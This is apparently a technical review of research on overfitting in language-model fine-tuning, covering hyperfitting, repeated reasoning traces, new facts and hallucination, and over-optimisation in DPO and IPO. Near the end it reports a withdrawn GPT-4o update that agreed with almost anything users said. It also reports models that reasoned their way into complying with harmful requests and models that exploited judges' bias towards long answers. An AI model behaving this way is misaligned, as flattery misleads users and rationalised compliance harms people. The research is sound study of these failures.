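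Both teams also used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal signals during training and makes memorisation harder. Their results support moderate overfitting but not unlimited training.

### Training to near-zero loss

Carlsson and colleagues went much further, training four language models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. They call this "hyperfitting". The data consisted only of text to continue, with no questions or instructions.

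Paid annotators then compared the models' continuations of 300 news, encyclopaedia and fiction passages with the original texts. The table shows how often they judged the model's continuation at least as good, for continuations of 224 tokens:

| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampled | Hyperfitted, greedy | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% | 245 → 467 |
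| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 34 → 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 36 → 389 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | Not tested | 52.4% | 29 → 255 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which tends to make ordinary models repeat themselves. Sampling from the likely tokens avoids much of this repetition without any training, so it is the fairer baseline. Compared with sampling, hyperfitting improved Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 4.4 points, and it brought no improvement on shorter continuations (50.1% against 50.5%). Much of the reported improvement therefore comes from reducing repetition, though smaller models gained more over sampling.

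The improvement in greedy decoding must come from a change in which tokens the model ranks first. If training had only made every prediction more confident, the most probable token would have stayed the same at each step, and greedy decoding would have produced the same text as before. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesise that reaching a very low loss teaches a model to rank acceptable tokens highest.

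The models rarely copied their training data. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with it, although the longest run was 40 tokens. Blocking such copying made little difference to the ratings.

The choice of training data made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 41% after hyperfitting on fiction and 66% after hyperfitting on news, though the researchers found no clear match between the type of text a model was trained on and the type it wrote well. They did not test what the models still knew, so these results give little evidence about forgetting.

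### Repeating long reasoning traces

More recent evidence comes from SFT on long reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem over thousands of tokens before answering. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three base models with the same number of updates, 51,200, each on one example. More epochs therefore meant fewer different examples. These are the average accuracies on two sets of competition maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions:

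| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo's accuracy more than doubled while its validation loss rose substantially. The researchers tuned each model's learning rate for the single-epoch run, so the set-up, if anything, favoured the larger datasets.

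Much of the gain came from models finishing their answers. Olmo models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer has no final result to mark, so the single-epoch models could hardly have scored above 24%. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the base model already had instead of teaching new ones, but they leave the full explanation open.

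Repetition helped Qwen3-4B only up to eight epochs, when it could predict 96% of the training tokens. At higher epoch counts, it lost more than half of its accuracy. Each row of the table also has fewer distinct examples than the one above, so the decline may come as much from having only 400 examples as from seeing them 128 times.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports a similar comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight epochs on 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on competition maths, while one epoch on 20,000 gave 48.0%. Repetition also improved instruction-following (63.4% against 59.8%). But eight epochs on all 20,000 examples, with larger batches, gave the best maths result (66.0%), so variety still helped.

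The researchers then tried to make the model overfit. Sixteen epochs did no general harm when the learning rate fell during training, but scores dropped on most benchmarks, including maths, when they doubled the rate to 10⁻⁴ and held it constant.

Kopiczko and colleagues also checked for forgetting with MMLU, the general knowledge test. Repeating 200 examples lowered Olmo's score less than a single pass over a larger dataset did, with the same number of updates. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of fixed answer options, which would miss damage to free-form writing. Joshi and colleagues found that kind of damage to be much larger.

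### Does repetition make answers less varied?

Overfitted models concentrate their probability on fewer tokens. In the hyperfitting experiment, the average probability of Llama 3.1 8B's top token rose from 48% to 74%. Carlsson and colleagues expect that ordinary sampling from such a model could produce nearly the same text every time. The hyperfitted model's continuations of different passages varied about as much as the original model's. But the experiment used greedy decoding, which gives only one continuation per passage, so it couldn't measure how much repeated answers to the same prompt would vary.

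The reasoning results give a rough indication of how much a model's answers vary. Kopiczko and colleagues sampled four or sixteen answers per question and recorded how often at least one was right. If a model always gave the same answer, this share would equal its average accuracy. After 128 epochs, Olmo solved 71.5% of questions at least once, up from 40.1% after one epoch. Its average accuracy at 128 epochs was 38.4%, so its answers still varied a good deal. For Qwen3-4B, the share of questions solved at least once fell from 50.7% at 16 epochs to 37.6% at 128.

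Each question in these tests has one correct answer. A loss of variety would probably matter more in stories or advice, where people want several different good answers, but neither experiment measured that directly.

### Learning facts the model did not know

The clearest evidence of harm to pretrained knowledge comes from an experiment on factual questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which questions PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model without instruction tuning, could already answer. They asked each question using ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown.

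They then trained the model on short questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the known facts much faster than the unknown ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model had learned every training example.

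Overfitting also reduced accuracy on facts the model had known well. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the model had originally answered correctly with every set of examples fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

Early stopping worked because the examples containing unknown facts had not yet done their harm. Removing them from the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy at the early stopping point, but a large difference after 50 epochs. The model fits these examples more slowly than known ones, probably because it has to store each unknown fact separately, whereas a single shift towards answering briefly from stored facts fits many known examples at once.

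Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the accuracies they measured during training:

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set. If half of the training examples are unknown facts, learning all of those facts lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question not in the training data. For example, training on unknown answers to "Where is this place?" could make the model worse at answering "Who founded this company?"

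The researchers attribute this to the model learning a general habit of giving answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support. To test a remedy, they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer was 61.8% both at the early stopping point and after 50 epochs, but after 50 epochs the model answered only 56% of the questions. It was right on about 34% of all questions, down from 39% without the remedy, but wrong on only 21% instead of 61%.

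It isn't clear how many of the old facts the model had lost, because Gekhman and colleagues did not try to recover them, unlike Zheng and colleagues in their experiment with invented biographies. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The model may therefore still store old answers but give new ones instead. Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 experiment used only one model and only SFT. They note that DPO may also introduce new facts, but leave that to later work.

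### Memorising the rules of a game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can follow rules that change after training. In their card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with jack, queen and king each worth 10, then told it that these cards were worth 11, 12 and 13. SFT lowered its success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, they replaced compass directions with "left" and "right" after training. Accuracy per step fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT and rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning.

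Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and traced most of it to the prompts. They trained models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the moves always called up, down, left and right. When the prompt gave the moves new names, such as numbers, the SFT models failed every time.

They then gave the new names in the prompt but still scored the moves by the old ones. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. Training it with random words for the moves in each example raised its success rate with numbered moves from 0% to 89%.

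Varied prompts did not help with harder puzzles. On puzzles with two boxes, Qwen scored 35% with fixed prompts and 33% with varied ones. Adding reasoning traces to the varied prompts raised the score to 58%, compared with 36% for reinforcement learning. But the traces came from another model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, so SFT's higher score partly reflects what reinforcement learning had found. Lin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method using the test scores, so all the results may be somewhat optimistic.

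Other work also suggests that the data matter. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT generalises as well as reinforcement learning when both use the same number of sampled answers, and better when the SFT data also come from a careful mix of sources. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. The original result is still a reason to be cautious about SFT on narrow data with fixed prompts, but it doesn't show that the SFT loss itself makes a model memorise.

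### Repetition or content?

The best way to separate the two is to keep the number of epochs the same and change the data:

| Model and training | Test | Less harmful data | More harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, 50 epochs | Factual questions | Partly known facts: 43.2% | Unknown facts: 25.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, 8 epochs | Coding | Checked reasoning traces: 55.1% | NuminaMath solutions: 20.4% |
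| Qwen2.5-7B, up to 15 epochs | Sokoban with numbered moves | Varied prompts: 89% | One fixed prompt: 0% |

In the first row, "partly known" means that the model answered correctly with some sets of worked examples but not others. Training on these facts for 50 epochs instead of stopping early lowered the score by only 0.4 points, compared with 11.7 points for unknown facts. In the second row, the base model scored 37.5% on coding before training. Eight epochs of SFT on one set of maths solutions raised this score a great deal, but eight epochs on another set, which *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* treats as lower in quality, nearly halved it.

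The effect of the training data also depends on how often the model sees it. Facts the model did not already know did little harm until it had seen them many times, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, success with renamed moves usually rose briefly before it collapsed. Stopping early can therefore limit the damage from poor data, and better data can make early stopping much less necessary.

Training on incorrect content does not always harm a model. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo on reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers, and it did about as well as with correct ones. After 16 epochs, it scored 40.0% on one set of maths problems with the wrong traces and 37.3% with the correct ones. The wrong traces may have come from harder problems, and a long attempt can teach useful methods even if its final answer is wrong. A short answer that the model doesn't already know contains no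 method for it to learn.

Fine-tuning on correct data can also make a model less safe. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, training on correct maths solutions with long reasoning traces made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models sometimes reasoned their way into complying, for example by deciding that a request was for educational purposes. Training on the solutions without the traces had a much smaller effect.

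Repetition is more clearly responsible for overconfidence, occasional copying of training text, and an eventual decline in performance when the dataset is very small or the learning rate stays high. Validation loss doesn't reliably distinguish these harms from harmless overfitting, since it also rose while Olmo improved. Gekhman and colleagues instead used accuracy on held-out questions to decide when to stop training, and that measure detected the damage from training on facts the model didn't know.

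## Does overfitting to preference data harm performance?

A model can learn to rank every preference pair in its training data correctly without visible harm to its chat answers, and some models have kept improving after that point. Moving too far from the reference model does cause harm, and this can happen before the model has seen any pair twice. Much of the evidence comes from language models used as judges, which tend to favour long answers. Results on tests of knowledge, coding and safety are mixed and depend heavily on the preference data.

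### Zephyr's three epochs

The best-known case of harmless overfitting is Zephyr-7B, the chat model whose weights changed so densely in the comparison of public checkpoints. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on Mistral 7B with about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four models' answers scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and a random one of the other three as the rejected response.

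After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly, which the researchers took as a sign of strong overfitting. To their surprise, its scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4 did not drop. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, and in AlpacaEval, it compares them with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
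| One epoch of DPO, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| One epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| One epoch of SFT, then one of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| One epoch of SFT, then three of DPO (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Nearly all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval came in the second and third epochs, when the model was training on pairs it had already learned to rank.

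The third row is close to the comparison that Thede and colleagues did not make, because SFT and DPO used the same chosen responses. The extra SFT lowered both scores, although the paper's text says it had no impact. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the reported peak learning rate for SFT is 40 times that for DPO. These benchmarks also don't measure forgetting.

Tunstall and colleagues then varied the length of both stages from one to three epochs. The best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. When SFT had run for more than one epoch, longer DPO training lowered the scores. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that responses lose probability faster during DPO after longer SFT. Overfitting in SFT may therefore make the model a worse starting point for DPO.

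### How far to trust the chat scores

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the Zephyr paper, was more cautious in *RLHF progress*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. The MT-Bench scores in the epoch experiment ranged only from 6.98 to 7.26, and he noted that people often regard differences of this size as noise. If they are noise, the experiment is weak evidence both that longer DPO helps after short SFT and that it hurts after long SFT.

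The AlpacaEval result is harder to dismiss, because the score rose by 4.5 points between one and three epochs of DPO and the paper gives an uncertainty of just over one point for each score. Lambert's team saw a similar pattern when they trained Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, with settings copied from Zephyr. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch of DPO, by 4 in the second and marginally in the third.

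But GPT-4 both rated the training pairs and judged the results. A model that learns to produce answers GPT-4 rates highly will do well on both benchmarks, whether or not people would find its answers more useful. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models trained on its own output and towards long answers that may be wrong. So the gains in the later epochs could be partly over-optimisation that GPT-4's scores can't reveal.

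The Zephyr paper also doesn't show how DPO affected the model's knowledge, because it reports the final model's scores on academic tests alongside those of other developers' models but doesn't give the scores from before DPO.

### What perfect training accuracy leaves open

DPO training accuracy doesn't depend on how large a positive margin is. At β = 0.1, accuracy is 100% whether every margin is 1 nat or 50 nats, but the loss is 0.644 in the first case, barely below its starting value of 0.693, and 0.007 in the second. The two models could behave very differently, since the first has changed the odds in each pair by a factor of 2.7 and the second by a factor of more than 10²¹.

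Training accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on held-out pairs. Suppose 80% of the labels in a dataset match what most people would prefer, and the rest come from raters with unusual tastes. A model that had learned the majority's taste perfectly would agree with 80% of the labels, both in training and on new data. A model with 100% training accuracy must have memorised the unusual labels too. Its accuracy on new pairs could stay near 80% if each memorised label affects only its own pair, but it could be much lower if the model generalises from those labels.

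Training software usually records accuracy on each batch just before the model learns from it. In the first epoch every pair is new, so this accuracy is similar to a held-out score. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every pair. A sharp rise in accuracy at that point shows that the model has retained something about the pairs, but not that its answers to other prompts have changed.

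Zephyr's training schedule may also have limited the effects of repetition. The learning rate peaked at only 5 × 10⁻⁷ and then fell linearly, so it was below 40% of that peak throughout the third epoch.

### Why the best-fitting margin can be infinite

The main theoretical worry about overfitting in DPO comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The best-fitting margin between two responses is finite only if raters disagree about which is better, and preference datasets often contain just one verdict per pair.

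Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. With a single rater, the observed preference for A is either 100% or 0%. Even with three raters, all will choose A about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). DPO then fits a preference that appears unanimous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward, so the ideal model gives B a probability of zero. This is true for every value of β, so β no longer determines where training would end.

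According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, standard RLHF avoids much of this problem because its separate reward model usually underfits the data. The ideal rewards would be infinite in RLHF too, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores moderate enough for the KL penalty to still have an effect. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

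They trace the problem to DPO valuing preferences by their log-odds. On that scale, raising the share of people who prefer an answer from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, so a model gains a lot by making near-certain preferences even more certain.

The argument concerns the end point of unlimited training, and real runs stop long before that. It also treats each response separately, whereas a language model shares its weights across all responses. If raters disagree about many similar pairs, their verdicts push those weights in partly opposite directions, even though each pair has only one verdict. This probably helps most in the first epoch, before the model has memorised individual pairs.

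### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' solution is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which values the preference probability itself instead of its log-odds. That probability can't exceed 1, so there is a limit to what the model can gain. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss, which for one pair with margin m is:

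IPO loss = (m − 1/(2τ))²

IPO's setting τ (tau) plays the role of β in DPO. At τ = 0.1 the target margin is 1/0.2 = 5 nats, and the loss rises again if the margin exceeds it. At a margin of 8 nats, IPO pushes the margin back down, whereas DPO at β = 0.1 still pushes it up with a weight of 0.31.

For a pair with several verdicts, setting the derivative of each average loss to zero gives the margin at which training would settle. With p for the share of verdicts that favour A, it is ln[p/(1 − p)]/β for DPO and (2p − 1)/(2τ) for IPO:

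| Verdicts favouring A | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 0.8 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 2.8 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 9.2 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | 5.0 nats |

A higher β reduces the DPO margin when there is some disagreement, but has no effect in the last row, where most real pairs belong. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that IPO also avoided overfitting in a small artificial experiment where DPO was prone to it.

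*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the odds between the two responses but not how far each one's probability moves from the reference. IPO therefore doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can also reach zero IPO loss and still favour the rejected response. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 8 nats and the target is a shift of 5 nats towards the chosen one, a model with zero loss still favours the rejected response by 3 nats.

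### Quality can peak within one epoch

The clearest evidence of harm concerns over-optimisation, not memorised preference pairs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied over-optimisation in ordinary RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second, the proxy, on the first model's labels. When they optimised a language model against the proxy, its proxy score kept rising, but its score from the first reward model rose and then fell.

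Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same thing happens with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss drops to zero once the margin is large enough. They ran each method for one epoch at each of seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

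With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL(π ‖ π_ref) increased. When β was small, most models did best after only a quarter of the epoch and then got worse. At that point the model had seen each pair at most once, so repetition can't have caused the decline.

A formula from the earlier work on reward models described the pattern well. If d is the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), then:

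quality ≈ d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, quality peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 nats and returns to its starting level at about 55 nats. A quadratic in d fits the results about as well, so the rise and fall matters more than the exact formula.

The smallest model did worst, with higher divergence and an almost immediate decline. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO did at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with it. SLiC did no better than DPO, although its loss also stops rewarding a margin beyond a fixed point. What helps may be that IPO pushes an excessive margin back down, rather than just having a finite target. (In this paper the IPO target is 1/β, or 10 nats at 0.1, so the same setting can mean different things in different papers.)

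Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to training pairs that leave the model underconstrained, since the loss doesn't stop probability from moving to responses outside the data. In a toy example with a single preference pair, all three methods, including IPO, moved substantial probability to such responses.

They also found that neither the loss nor the share of pairs a model ranked correctly predicted its win rate. For IPO, win rate had a weak positive correlation with ranking accuracy, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer therefore can't pick the best checkpoint by choosing the one that ranks pairs most accurately.

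These results are compatible with Zephyr's. Mistral 7B is a much stronger model than any of the Pythias, and Zephyr's DPO run combined a moderate β with a very low learning rate. Its developers didn't report how far the model moved from the reference, but it could well have stayed on the rising side of the curve for all three epochs. The number of epochs would then matter mainly because more training usually takes the model further from the reference.

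### Longer answers that look better

Answer length makes it harder to tell improvement from over-optimisation. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO at β = 0.1 produced answers 71% longer than the SFT model's for Mistral and 36% longer for Llama. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the rejected responses. DPO lowers the probability of every token in a rejected response, including the one that ends it, so the model may become less likely to end its answers. Another likely cause is that the preferred answers in the data are often longer.

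Yang and colleagues correct for answer length by multiplying each win rate by the length of GPT-4's answers divided by the length of the model's. After this correction, their own method, RoPO, beats DPO on all three chat benchmarks with both models. With Mistral, though, the lead comes entirely from RoPO's shorter answers. Undoing the correction with the average lengths they report puts DPO slightly ahead on all three benchmarks. Whether RoPO improves on DPO for Mistral therefore depends on how much a reader minds longer answers.

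DPO can also over-optimise features other than length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, quality still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. They also found that length explained more of the change in a response's log-probability for smaller models and for models that had to stay close to the reference. They hypothesise that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the data first.

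Human judges can be misled too. Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because it agreed with almost anything users told it. It had scored well on standard benchmarks and users had preferred it in comparison tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was wrong. OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, not DPO, but a preference test would miss the same fault in a DPO model.

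Lambert also notes that preference training reliably raises scores from language-model judges, while people's ratings in real use rise by less. Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint that was better at maths, coding and reasoning instead of the ones that did best on judged chat benchmarks.

### Knowledge, reasoning and coding

Yang and colleagues also tested for forgetting, and here DPO's cost was small. They first trained Llama 3 8B on eight commonsense question sets until it stopped improving, then put it through SFT or preference training on general chat data. These are its average accuracies on the commonsense questions afterwards:

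| Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| SFT | 57.9% |
| DPO | 83.8% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 70.4% |
| IPO | 85.1% |
| DPO with LoRA | 85.0% |
| RoPO | 85.4% |

The gap between SFT and DPO is striking because both ran for one epoch at the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶. The paper doesn't explain the gap. SFT used UltraChat while DPO used UltraFeedback, and it is unclear from the description whether the DPO model had also been through SFT. If it had, DPO recovered 26 points of accuracy, much like the recoveries that Thede and colleagues saw.

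Many of the errors also seem to come from answering in the wrong format. Models wrote out the content of an option instead of choosing one, or replied that they didn't know. With the length penalty, accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell to 25%, whereas a model that had only forgotten the facts would still get about half of them right by guessing.

Yang and colleagues show that DPO lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on tasks the model had only recently learned. They attribute the drop to overfitting, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because they trained for a single epoch and don't report how well the model fitted its training pairs.

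Longer runs are more informative about repetition. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO on 14 preference datasets, for three epochs each. These are four of the results, as average benchmark scores:

| Preference data | Factual knowledge | Coding | Safety | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 55.4 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
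| UltraFeedback | 55.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| StackExchange | 55.7 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | 55.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

Ivison and colleagues measured factual knowledge with MMLU, and scores stayed within a point of the SFT model's on all 14 datasets. This is good evidence that three epochs of DPO at a low learning rate do little harm to a model's knowledge, at least on a multiple-choice test in English. But *RLHF progress* reports that DPO greatly lowered the scores of both Zephyr and Tülu 2 on TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages. Multilingual ability was also DPO's weak point in Thede and colleagues' results, and Ivison and colleagues didn't test it.

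Performance on coding and safety depended on the data. Safety fell after training on data from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote for the answers they prefer, but this was probably not overfitting. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers, in which case the model accurately learned their preferences.

Losses in coding don't consistently rise or fall with the amount of training. Cutting the StackExchange data from 500,000 pairs to about 61,000 roughly halved the loss, from 5.5 points to 2.7. But cutting another dataset, Nectar, from 180,000 pairs to the same size roughly tripled the loss, from 1.9 points to 6.1.

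Ivison and colleagues varied training length only for PPO, the reinforcement learning method they compared with DPO. With more training, AlpacaEval scores rose, but scores for grade-school maths and following precise instructions fell. The same could happen with DPO, and a developer who checked only chat scores such as AlpacaEval would miss it. Such losses aren't inevitable, however. Lambert points to three more recent open models, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers report broad gains from the preference stage, including in maths and coding for Tülu 3.

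### Which remedies have evidence?

When β is small, there is good evidence for stopping early, since the models Rafailov and colleagues trained often peaked a quarter of the way through the data. But as a general rule, training for fewer epochs would have been bad advice for Zephyr and Tülu 2, at least judging by their chat scores. It makes more sense to save checkpoints during training and choose between them using a range of tests, including some that don't rely on a judge.

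A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which avoids the worst of the decline, but the model also learns less. When Yang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 0.3, answers became shorter and length-adjusted win rates fell for both models on all three chat benchmarks. For Llama on AlpacaEval 2, the rate dropped from 10.8% to 8.0%, close to the SFT model's 7.5%.

IPO has the best evidence of preserving the original model. It was less prone to over-optimisation in the Pythia experiments, and it maintained Llama's commonsense accuracy. It was also the only established preference method in Yang and colleagues' comparison that didn't make the text less varied. But its chat scores were below DPO's at β = 0.1 in all six cases. Yang and colleagues set τ to 2 for IPO, which by the formula above gives a target of only 0.25 nats. Some software averages the log-ratios over tokens, which would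 make that target much looser, so it's hard to tell how strongly IPO was constraining the model.

Label smoothing deals with the infinite margin directly, by treating every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(β · m) − ε · log σ(−β · m)

Label smoothing adds artificial disagreement to each pair, so the loss has its minimum at β · m = ln[(1 − ε)/ε]. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target for m is 22 nats. This target is finite but limits m only loosely, because the weight of an ordinary DPO pair has already fallen to 0.1 at that value. Label smoothing seems most useful when many labels are wrong, but none of the experiments described here tested it, so this argument relies on the formula alone.

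Another approach is to restrict how the weights can change. RoPO treats each neuron's weights as a vector, and is based on the assumption that the angles between these vectors hold much of the model's knowledge. Training can rotate all the vectors in a layer together and change their lengths, but the angles between them stay fixed. This preserved commonsense accuracy and gave the best length-adjusted chat scores. However, DPO with LoRA preserved accuracy almost as well without fixing the angles, so most of the protection may come from giving the weights fewer ways to change.
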